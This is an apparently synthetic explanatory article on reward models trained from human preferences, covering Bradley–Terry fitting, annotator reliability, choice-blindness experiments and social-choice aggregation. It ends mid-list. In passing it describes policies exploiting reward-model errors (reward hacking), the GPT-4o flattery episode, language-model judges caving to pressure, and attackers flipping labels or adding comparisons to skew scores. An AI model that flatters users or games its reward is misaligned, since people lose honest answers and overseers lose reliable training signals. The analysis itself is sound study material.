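# How far reward models learned from human preferences can be manipulated, and how well they are calibrated

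## What a preference-trained reward model is, and what can go wrong with its scores

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers train it on choices made by annotators, who may be paid workers or ordinary users. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model to give higher scores to the kinds of responses people pick. Developers then use the scores to train a second language model to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

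Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point at the start of its survey. Nobody has a formula for a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive. During training, the reward model's scores take the place of these human judgments, so any error in the scores becomes an error in what the language model learns.

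### From two responses to a score

As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the procedure starts from a language model that has already had some supervised training on good example answers. It then runs like this:

1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. An annotator picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one pairwise comparison.
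3. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such comparisons.
4. They train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that earn high scores.

An early large example is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had annotators chat with a language model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate exercise, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Annotators could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally weighted binary choices.

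Fitting the scores requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$ for the preference rate, the share of the population that prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

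Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted preference rate is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The predicted rate is 50% for a gap of 0, about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3.

This is an assumption about people, and it can be false. Halpern and colleagues note that other increasing functions could replace $\sigma$, each with a different assumption about the randomness in people's choices. All of these models require the gaps between scores to add up. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, each of those gaps is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. A real population may not fit this pattern.

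Training looks for the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. With $y^+$ for the response that the annotator picked and $y^-$ for the other, it minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair of responses, and 73 choose A while 27 choose B. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the total loss is 69.3. If it scores A 1 point higher, the loss falls to 58.3. At 2 points the loss rises to 66.7, because widening the gap adds more loss on the 27 labels for B than it removes on the 73 for A. The loss is lowest at a gap of very nearly 1, where the model predicts the 73–27 split that occurred.

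Real datasets rarely look like this. Usually one person judges each pair, once, and the reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs. When all of a pair's labels agree, as they must when there is only one, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss on that pair. The gap stops growing because the same parameters must also fit every other comparison, and because developers stop training at some point (Bai and colleagues typically made a single pass through the data). The size of a gap therefore depends partly on people's judgments and partly on training.

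Only the differences between scores appear in these formulas, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference rate. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that the best policy also stays the same. We therefore can't tell which of two responses is better from a score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another.

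By contrast, doubling every score changes every predicted probability except 50%, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. A gap of 1 between two responses becomes a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 73% to 88%. A developer who checks only whether the reward model puts the right response first will see no difference between the two versions, though at most one of them can have the right probabilities.

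### Training a policy on the scores

The obvious way to use the scores would be to train the policy for the highest average score and nothing else. Developers usually subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses written by the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto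 a handful of high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, at least for a policy free to take any form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores 1 point above another has its odds against that response multiplied by $e$, about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. The scale of the scores also matters here, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.

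How much the penalty restrains a policy varies in practice. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward. They suspected it was unnecessary.

They also concede that they had no good reason to use the score itself as the reward, except that earlier work had done so. I think this matters because the policy objective adds up the scores as if a gap of 2 were worth twice as much to someone as a gap of 1. The scores are fitted to predict choices, and nothing in the fit makes that assumption true.

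Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ replaces the score in the logistic loss above. Developers then minimise that loss directly over the policy, using the same comparisons.

### Where laboratories use them now

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward, and in some kinds of task other sources have replaced them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists three kinds of reward in the stage that trains general behaviour. Fixed rules check features such as whether a response follows an instruction or a format. Another language model grades responses to requests that have a reference answer. For open-ended requests without one, a reward model trained on human preference data supplies a score.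 The report says well-designed rules prevent reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards in ways its developers did not want. It does not say this of the preference-trained scores, which it describes as covering a broader range of requests and improving helpfulness and engagement.

DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, went further and dropped the conventional reward model altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that a program cannot check, the language model being trained also judges responses, guided by rubrics (lists of explicit criteria), which leaves only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek reports that this improved performance. But it mostly moves the problem from the reward model to the new judge, since, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, rubric-based training depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

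Anthropic still has people choose between responses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. These descriptions show that human choices enter the training, but not in what form or with what weight.

A developer can also use a reward model without collecting any choices. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, takes its scores from a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and its prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Anyone who trains on the public model's scores inherits its flaws, whether they come from its labels or from how it was fitted to them.

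### Three questions about the scores

Fitting a reward model combines conflicting preferences into a single score for each response. Such conflicts are common. In Anthropic's 2022 data, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The standard interpretation treats this disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. Halpern and colleagues object that people often want different things, in which case the fit works as a voting rule that nobody chose. Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average rate at which people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

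Another concern is who can manipulate the scores, and how far. This depends partly on whether the procedure is strategyproof, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It also depends on quantities such as how many labels an attacker would have to change.

A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response, they do so about 73% of the time. Calibration error measures the average gap between the predicted and actual rates. Bai and colleagues found very good calibration in reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slight under-confidence in those trained on both helpfulness and harmfulness comparisons. They also found that calibration got worse at high scores, the range that training pushes the policy toward.

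These questions overlap. If all 100 annotators in the earlier example preferred A, but someone flipped 27 of their labels before training, the reward model would receive the same 73 and 27 labels as before and learn the same gap of 1. It would predict that about 73% of annotators prefer A, which matches the labels but is badly wrong about the annotators. Because the loss depends only on the labels, it can't distinguish real disagreement from tampering.

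### Who supplies the input

Most of the labels presumably come from annotators who honestly report what they prefer, but honest annotators can still be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying is not helpful, yet the annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

A strategic annotator gives labels that differ from their real preferences to get a policy they like better. How much one annotator can achieve this way depends on how many labels they supply, and a few people can supply most of them. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

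Attackers corrupt data by flipping labels or adding their own comparisons so that the reward model errs in a direction they choose. They need not be annotators or care which responses are better.

Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for their own reasons, mostly without thinking about training a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on these votes. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The failure required no attacker or dishonest votes, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the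 votes from that of the other changes, so the case only suggests that they contributed.

Finally, whoever or whatever writes the responses can exploit errors in the reward model's scores without changing any labels. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent, confident and wrong about the number of electors. Their reward models strongly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues note that the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so a human-written answer was probably unlike their training data. During RLHF, however, the policy itself writes most of the responses. It produces hundreds of thousands of them, and training reinforces the ones that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

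## What annotators' choices record

A reward model can match its training labels closely and still be wrong, because the labels may not be what its developers wanted it to match. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, in which case their choices bind the designers because of whom the annotators represent, much as a legislature's votes do. On this account, the role determines what counts as an error:

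| Role | A task that suits it | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Choosing a tone for replies | A label that the designers would not have given |
| Evidence about a fact | Checking a medication dosage | A label that gets the fact wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Judging offensiveness | A sample that splits differently from the community |
| Authority | Deciding whether to take sides in a political controversy | An unrepresentative panel, or designers who overrule it |

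Anthropic's researchers and annotators disagreed on about 37% of comparisons. If the annotators' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, their labels in those cases were mistakes, and the remedy is clearer instructions or different annotators. If their job was to show what users like, a researcher's disagreement isn't evidence that a label is wrong.

Coyne finds both approaches in the early literature. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they screened prospective annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne classes this as using annotators for evidence.

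The annotators' role also determines whether a reward model should predict a preference rate. When annotators represent a community, developers want to know about a 60–40 split, which a majority label discards. When annotators extend the designers' judgment or establish a fact, Coyne thinks a majority label is usually enough. When annotators have authority, whether the majority should simply win is a question of fairness.

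Instructions often don't specify the annotator's role. OpenAI asked annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one annotator might judge by company policy and another by their own standards. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity partly explains why annotators disagree so often, and recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, under the role that suits it.

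### What a person weighs when choosing

Even with the role settled, developers have to assume something about what drives a choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this in a simpler setting than language, where people compare two short segments of an agent's behaviour. The usual assumption was that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

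$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onward.

Suppose each step costs 1 point and the goal is 5 steps away, so $V^*$ at the start is −5. An agent that takes two steps toward the goal collects −2 and ends at a value of −3, for a regret of 0. An agent that takes two steps away also collects −2 but ends at −7, for a regret of 4. The partial returns are equal, so the older model predicts that people will split evenly. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that about 98% will prefer the first agent.

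Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare a delivery agent's routes on a grid. The agent earned rewards for reaching the destination and penalties for rough roads or hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned under the regret model led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is easier on a small grid than in a subject they don't know.

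They also proved that the older model can lose information no matter how many comparisons it gets. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change how the partial returns of equal-length segments compare. But if the constant changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

For language models, regret and partial return make the same predictions when two responses answer the same prompt and nothing follows. Their predictions can differ when the conversation continues. An annotator may prefer a clarifying question, useless in itself, because it will lead to a better answer in the next turn. An ordinary reward model would treat that choice as evidence that the question is valuable in its own right. This is an extrapolation from grids to dialogue that the experiment did not test.

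### Whether people notice a changed answer

Both models assume that annotators have preferences and choose according to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold these preferences with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice and checks whether they notice. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, subjects noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

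Wu had 50 online workers each judge 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen response on its own and asked them to justify choosing it. In four of these cases per person, Wu instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that presented it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

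In 42 cases, people justified their choice by praising features of the substituted response. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, although they did not object to the swap. Another 71 justifications were too vague to trace to either response ("Good response. I like it"). Language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checks. In about a third of the swaps, then, people seem to have had a preference and kept it after the swap.

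Wu takes the result to undermine the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable. I think it supports a narrower conclusion, that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded choice is a weak check on the record. The participants had already chosen when the swap took place, and an ordinary annotation platform would have saved the original click, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. The participants' agreement with the labels already in the dataset is more direct evidence of label quality, and it was only 56.1%, against 50% by chance.

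Developers who distrust human labels can use language models as judges instead, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked why that one was better. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. When the models stated only their choice, leaving no reasons to look back at, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. The largest reported rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still almost never accepted the claim.

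Open pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other response in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. A judge that scores each pair in a single pass never receives such a message, so the finding matters most where a judge's verdict can be challenged over several turns.

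### What wrong labels do to the scores

To see how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at a swap rate of 16.3% in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one.

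Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks as annotators did, fell much more slowly. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it at chance. When trained on unswapped labels, the model was only about 17 points better than chance, so swapping 30% removed roughly a quarter of its advantage. Wu's description of accuracy as "virtually unchanged" therefore seems too generous.

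In a Bradley–Terry fit, random label swaps shrink the gaps between scores before they change the ranking, because they pull every preference rate toward 50% but not past it. If 88% of people prefer A to B and 20% of the labels are swapped at random, about 73% of the labels still favour A. The best-fitting gap falls from 2 to about 1, and A still ranks above B.

Swapping labels did more harm on close calls, where the score gap between the two responses was small. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed the clean model's preference on 40% of test pairs when the swaps were on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and on 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest. People's choices are probably also least stable on close calls.

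Wu tested the corrupted reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A small Google model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the clean reward model's scores served as a proxy for true quality. Selecting with the clean model raised this proxy score by 0.335 points, compared with about zero for the model trained with half its labels swapped. The corrupted model's own scores for the responses it selected still rose as N grew.

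Both parts of this result were predictable, because labels swapped half the time carry no information about preferences, and the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are random. In practice, though, a developer who sees only the reward model's own scores can't tell the useless model from the good one.

### Answers without opinions

Wu's swaps were artificial, so we can't infer from them how many ordinary labels are arbitrary. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for instability in ratings people had given in the normal way. They borrow from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers.

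Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but wants to complete the task. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from misreading or misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, even if these are still forming. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

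To tell these apart, they change something that should not matter and see whether the answer changes too. Write $r_a(i,c)$ for annotator $a$'s answer to item $i$ under conditions $c$. Over a set $I$ of items that the annotator answers under two conditions,

$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(i,c_1) = r_a(i,c_2)\big],$$

which is the share of answers that stay the same. The two conditions can differ in date, in wording, or in the order in which the responses appear. Someone who picks at random between two responses will score about 0.5. Instability over time points to non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording to constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order to careless answering. None of these tests will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the designers meant "informative".

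For the test over time, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference still taking shape. Because these cases include only inconsistent answers, the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. Scores are also a harder test of consistency than pairwise comparisons, since someone whose use of the scale drifts may still pick the same response from a pair.

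The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But most of the paired ratings (70.8%) were within 15 points of each other.

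The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a different measure of consistency, which needs no repeated items. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio and simulated votes by panels of five. Replacing panels drawn from everyone with panels from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, while using panels from the less consistent half flipped 11.

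These counts don't obviously give 18.6%. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the 18.6% includes both counts, removing the inconsistent half flips only about 11% of labels.

A more serious problem is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about spotting signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for encouragement has high variance within the theme and so looks inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to everything on the theme looks consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The filter could be selecting stricter annotators rather than better ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

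### Weighting annotators by reliability

A gentler alternative is to keep every annotator and give more weight to the reliable ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference: for A, for B, or a tie. They then estimate the true preferences and the annotators' error rates together:

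1. Given current estimates of the true preferences, work out how often each annotator answers A, B or "tie" when the truth is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie.
2. Use these rates to recompute the probability of each possible truth for every comparison.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The second step uses Bayes' rule to estimate the truth for each comparison. The probability of truth $t$ for comparison $i$ is proportional to $\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$, where $\pi_t$ is the overall frequency of truth $t$, $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer. An annotator's reliability is their average rate of correct answers across the three possible truths. The researchers discard the comparisons they infer to be ties and give more weight in training to those on which reliable annotators agree.

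The benefits so far are modest and uneven. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the method raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama model on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the Llama gain may come from dropping doubtful comparisons, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. Removing the comparisons annotators felt least confident about, without reliability weighting, brought the Llama model to 45.2%. The reliability scores can also be misleading, because most of the annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

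The greater danger is to people who sincerely disagree with the majority. Suppose three of five annotators like brief replies and two like thorough ones. The three usually win the vote, so the method might estimate that they are right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Now take a comparison where two of the three choose A, while the third joins the minority in choosing B. B has won the vote by three to two. Leaving ties aside and treating A and B as equally likely beforehand, the method gives A a probability of

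$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4^2}{0.9^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4^2 \;+\; 0.1^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6^2} = 80\%.$$

The minority has lost a vote that it won, because it lost earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference is a statistical device and does not imply one objectively correct answer. But an error rate needs a standard, and the standard here is the inferred preference. That standard is reasonable if annotators are checking facts or extending the designers' judgment. If they are supposed to represent a population, using it treats minority preferences as noise, which Coyne warns against.

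Repeating questions could help to separate careless annotators, who will often contradict their own earlier answers, from sincere dissenters, who will mostly repeat them. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

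## How one score is fitted to conflicting judgments

Removing every careless answer would still leave people who sincerely disagree, and a reward model has only one score per response with which to represent them. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues imagine five people ranking three colours, which stand for three responses to one prompt:

| | First | Second | Third |
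|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bob | red | green | blue |
| Carla, Dario, Eve | blue | red | green |

If all five judge every pair, they make 15 choices. Red wins 7 of them, 5 against green and 2 against blue. Blue wins 6, 3 against each rival. Green wins 2, both against blue.

Three of the five prefer blue to red, and three prefer blue to green. Blue is therefore what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival in a majority vote. It is also the first choice of a majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives red the highest score.

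### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Red ranks first because the fit orders responses by their Borda scores. The proof relies on the idealised assumptions that people judge every pair of responses to a prompt equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.

Take two responses $y$ and $z$, and write $d = r(y) - r(z)$ for the gap between their scores. Averaged over the population, this pair adds

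$$-P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(d) \;-\; \big(1 - P(y \succ z)\big)\log \sigma(-d)$$

to the logistic loss. The derivative with respect to $r(y)$ simplifies to $\sigma(d) - P(y \succ z)$, the predicted preference rate minus the observed one. Changing $r(y)$ affects every pair that contains $y$, so the full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

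At the lowest loss, this derivative is zero for every response, so the prediction errors for each response cancel out. Its average predicted win rate therefore equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score.

The remaining step is to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Adding ½ to each side of the equation for $y$, as if $y$ had also tied with itself, means that every response is compared with the same set of responses. The predicted side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ sums over all the responses. Every term of $f$ increases with $t$, so a response with more observed wins must have a higher fitted score.

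Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in 1929 while working out how to rate players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. These early derivations assumed that the preference rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF and proved it without assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results in 2014.

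Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that differences between people are only one source of conflict. They call anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input "hidden context". For example, Anthropic's 2022 data contains some comparisons labeled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both isn't given the instruction behind each label, so it averages over the two instructions just as it averages over people.

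The loss sometimes has no minimum. If all five people preferred blue to both rivals, for example, raising blue's score would always lower the loss. Adding a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, guarantees a solution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the observed average then equals the predicted average plus $\lambda r(y)$. The penalty pulls predictions toward 50%, but the scores still follow the Borda ranking.

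### Matching the averages but missing every pair

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set green's score to 0 and write $a$ for red's score and $b$ for blue's. Red's observed win rates are 100% against green and 40% against blue, and blue's are 60% against each rival. Matching the totals gives

$$\sigma(a) + \sigma(a-b) = 1.4, \qquad \sigma(b) + \sigma(b-a) = 1.2.$$

The solution is about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. These scores imply the following preference rates:

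| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The predicted rates for each color have exactly the same average as the observed rates, which is 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green. But each individual prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and the prediction for red and blue is on the wrong side of 50%. More labels would not help, because the calculation already uses the whole population's complete preferences.

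A policy trained on these scores can greatly enlarge red's small lead. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the score gap of 0.31 multiplies red's odds over blue by about 21.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this outcome counterintuitive and argue that the majority's choice should win. The case for red is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours responses that do fairly well against most alternatives and lowers the rank of polarising ones. Critics object that this rewards blandness. The rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels, so we can't use them to determine which colour would leave the five people better off.

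A rule that favours compromise may also fail to protect minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps most users only a little and greatly harms the few who need it.

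### Labels that keep only the majority's choice

Many developers collect several labels for each pair but train the reward model only on the majority's choice, so the training data don't record whether the split was 60–40 or unanimous. The matching of averages still applies, but a response's observed win rate is now the share of its rivals that it beats in a majority vote. This ranking method is Copeland's rule, which the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Blue wins two majority contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now comes first.

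Majority voting preserves the majority's choice but makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate. After the vote, the data contain no sign that anyone preferred red to blue, so training pushes the predicted rate for blue over red toward 100%, although the true rate is 60%.

Suppose each pair has only one label, so one of the five people, picked at random for each pair, decides it instead of the majority. Red finishes alone in first place 40% of the time and blue 36%. In the remaining 24%, each colour wins one contest and all three tie. A real reward model pools many similar pairs, which should bring the rates back toward the true splits and the ranking toward Borda's.

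### When majorities go in a circle

Complete votes can produce the same kind of tie. Suppose one person ranks red, blue, green; another ranks green, red, blue; and a third ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

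Each colour wins 3 of the 9 choices, so all three have equal Borda scores and equal fitted scores. The reward model predicts 50% for every pair, but the true split is 67–33. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that randomness in training would probably leave one colour slightly ahead and bias the policy toward it, although nothing in the preferences favours that colour.

They propose replacing the single winner with a maximal lottery, which is a distribution over responses. If we draw one response from this lottery and one from any other distribution, on average at least as many people prefer the lottery's response as prefer the other one. In the three-person cycle, the lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. In the five-person example, it always picks blue. A family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback approximates such lotteries by training a policy on pairwise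 preference rates without converting them into scores.

### Which responses people compare

Removing green from the five-person example reverses the fitted ranking of red and blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. Blue beats red by 60% to 40%, and the fit now places blue about 0.41 points higher.

The reversal happens at a definite point. Let $g$ be green's share of the responses that developers sample for comparison. Against an opponent that is red or blue, red's win rate is 10 percentage points below blue's, if we count a colour facing itself as a tie. Against green, it is 40 points above blue's. The difference between their Borda scores is therefore

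$$-0.1\,(1-g) + 0.4\,g = 0.5\,g - 0.1,$$

so red outranks blue exactly when green makes up more than 20% of the sample.

In RLHF a language model writes the responses, so its tendencies largely determine this share. If that model learns to avoid green, scores fitted to the next round of comparisons can rank blue above red even though people's preferences haven't changed. Someone who can add comparisons to the dataset could cause the same reversal without submitting any false labels.

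The property that fails here is what social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Other rules fail it too. Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can have this property along with a few other basic ones, such as not letting one person decide everything. A defender of Borda's rule can also argue that green is relevant, because everyone's preference for red over green is evidence of red's broad appeal. That argument is much weaker when green's share of the sample depends on what a language model happened to generate.

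### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Suppose the sample contains red, blue, green and three paraphrases of red, each equally often, and people are indifferent between the four versions of red. Adding the paraphrases cuts green's share of the sample from a third to a sixth, so blue overtakes red.

Procaccia and colleagues define a property that would rule this out. A procedure is robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and hardly changes any other score. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property, and repair it by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions:

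1. Represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together.
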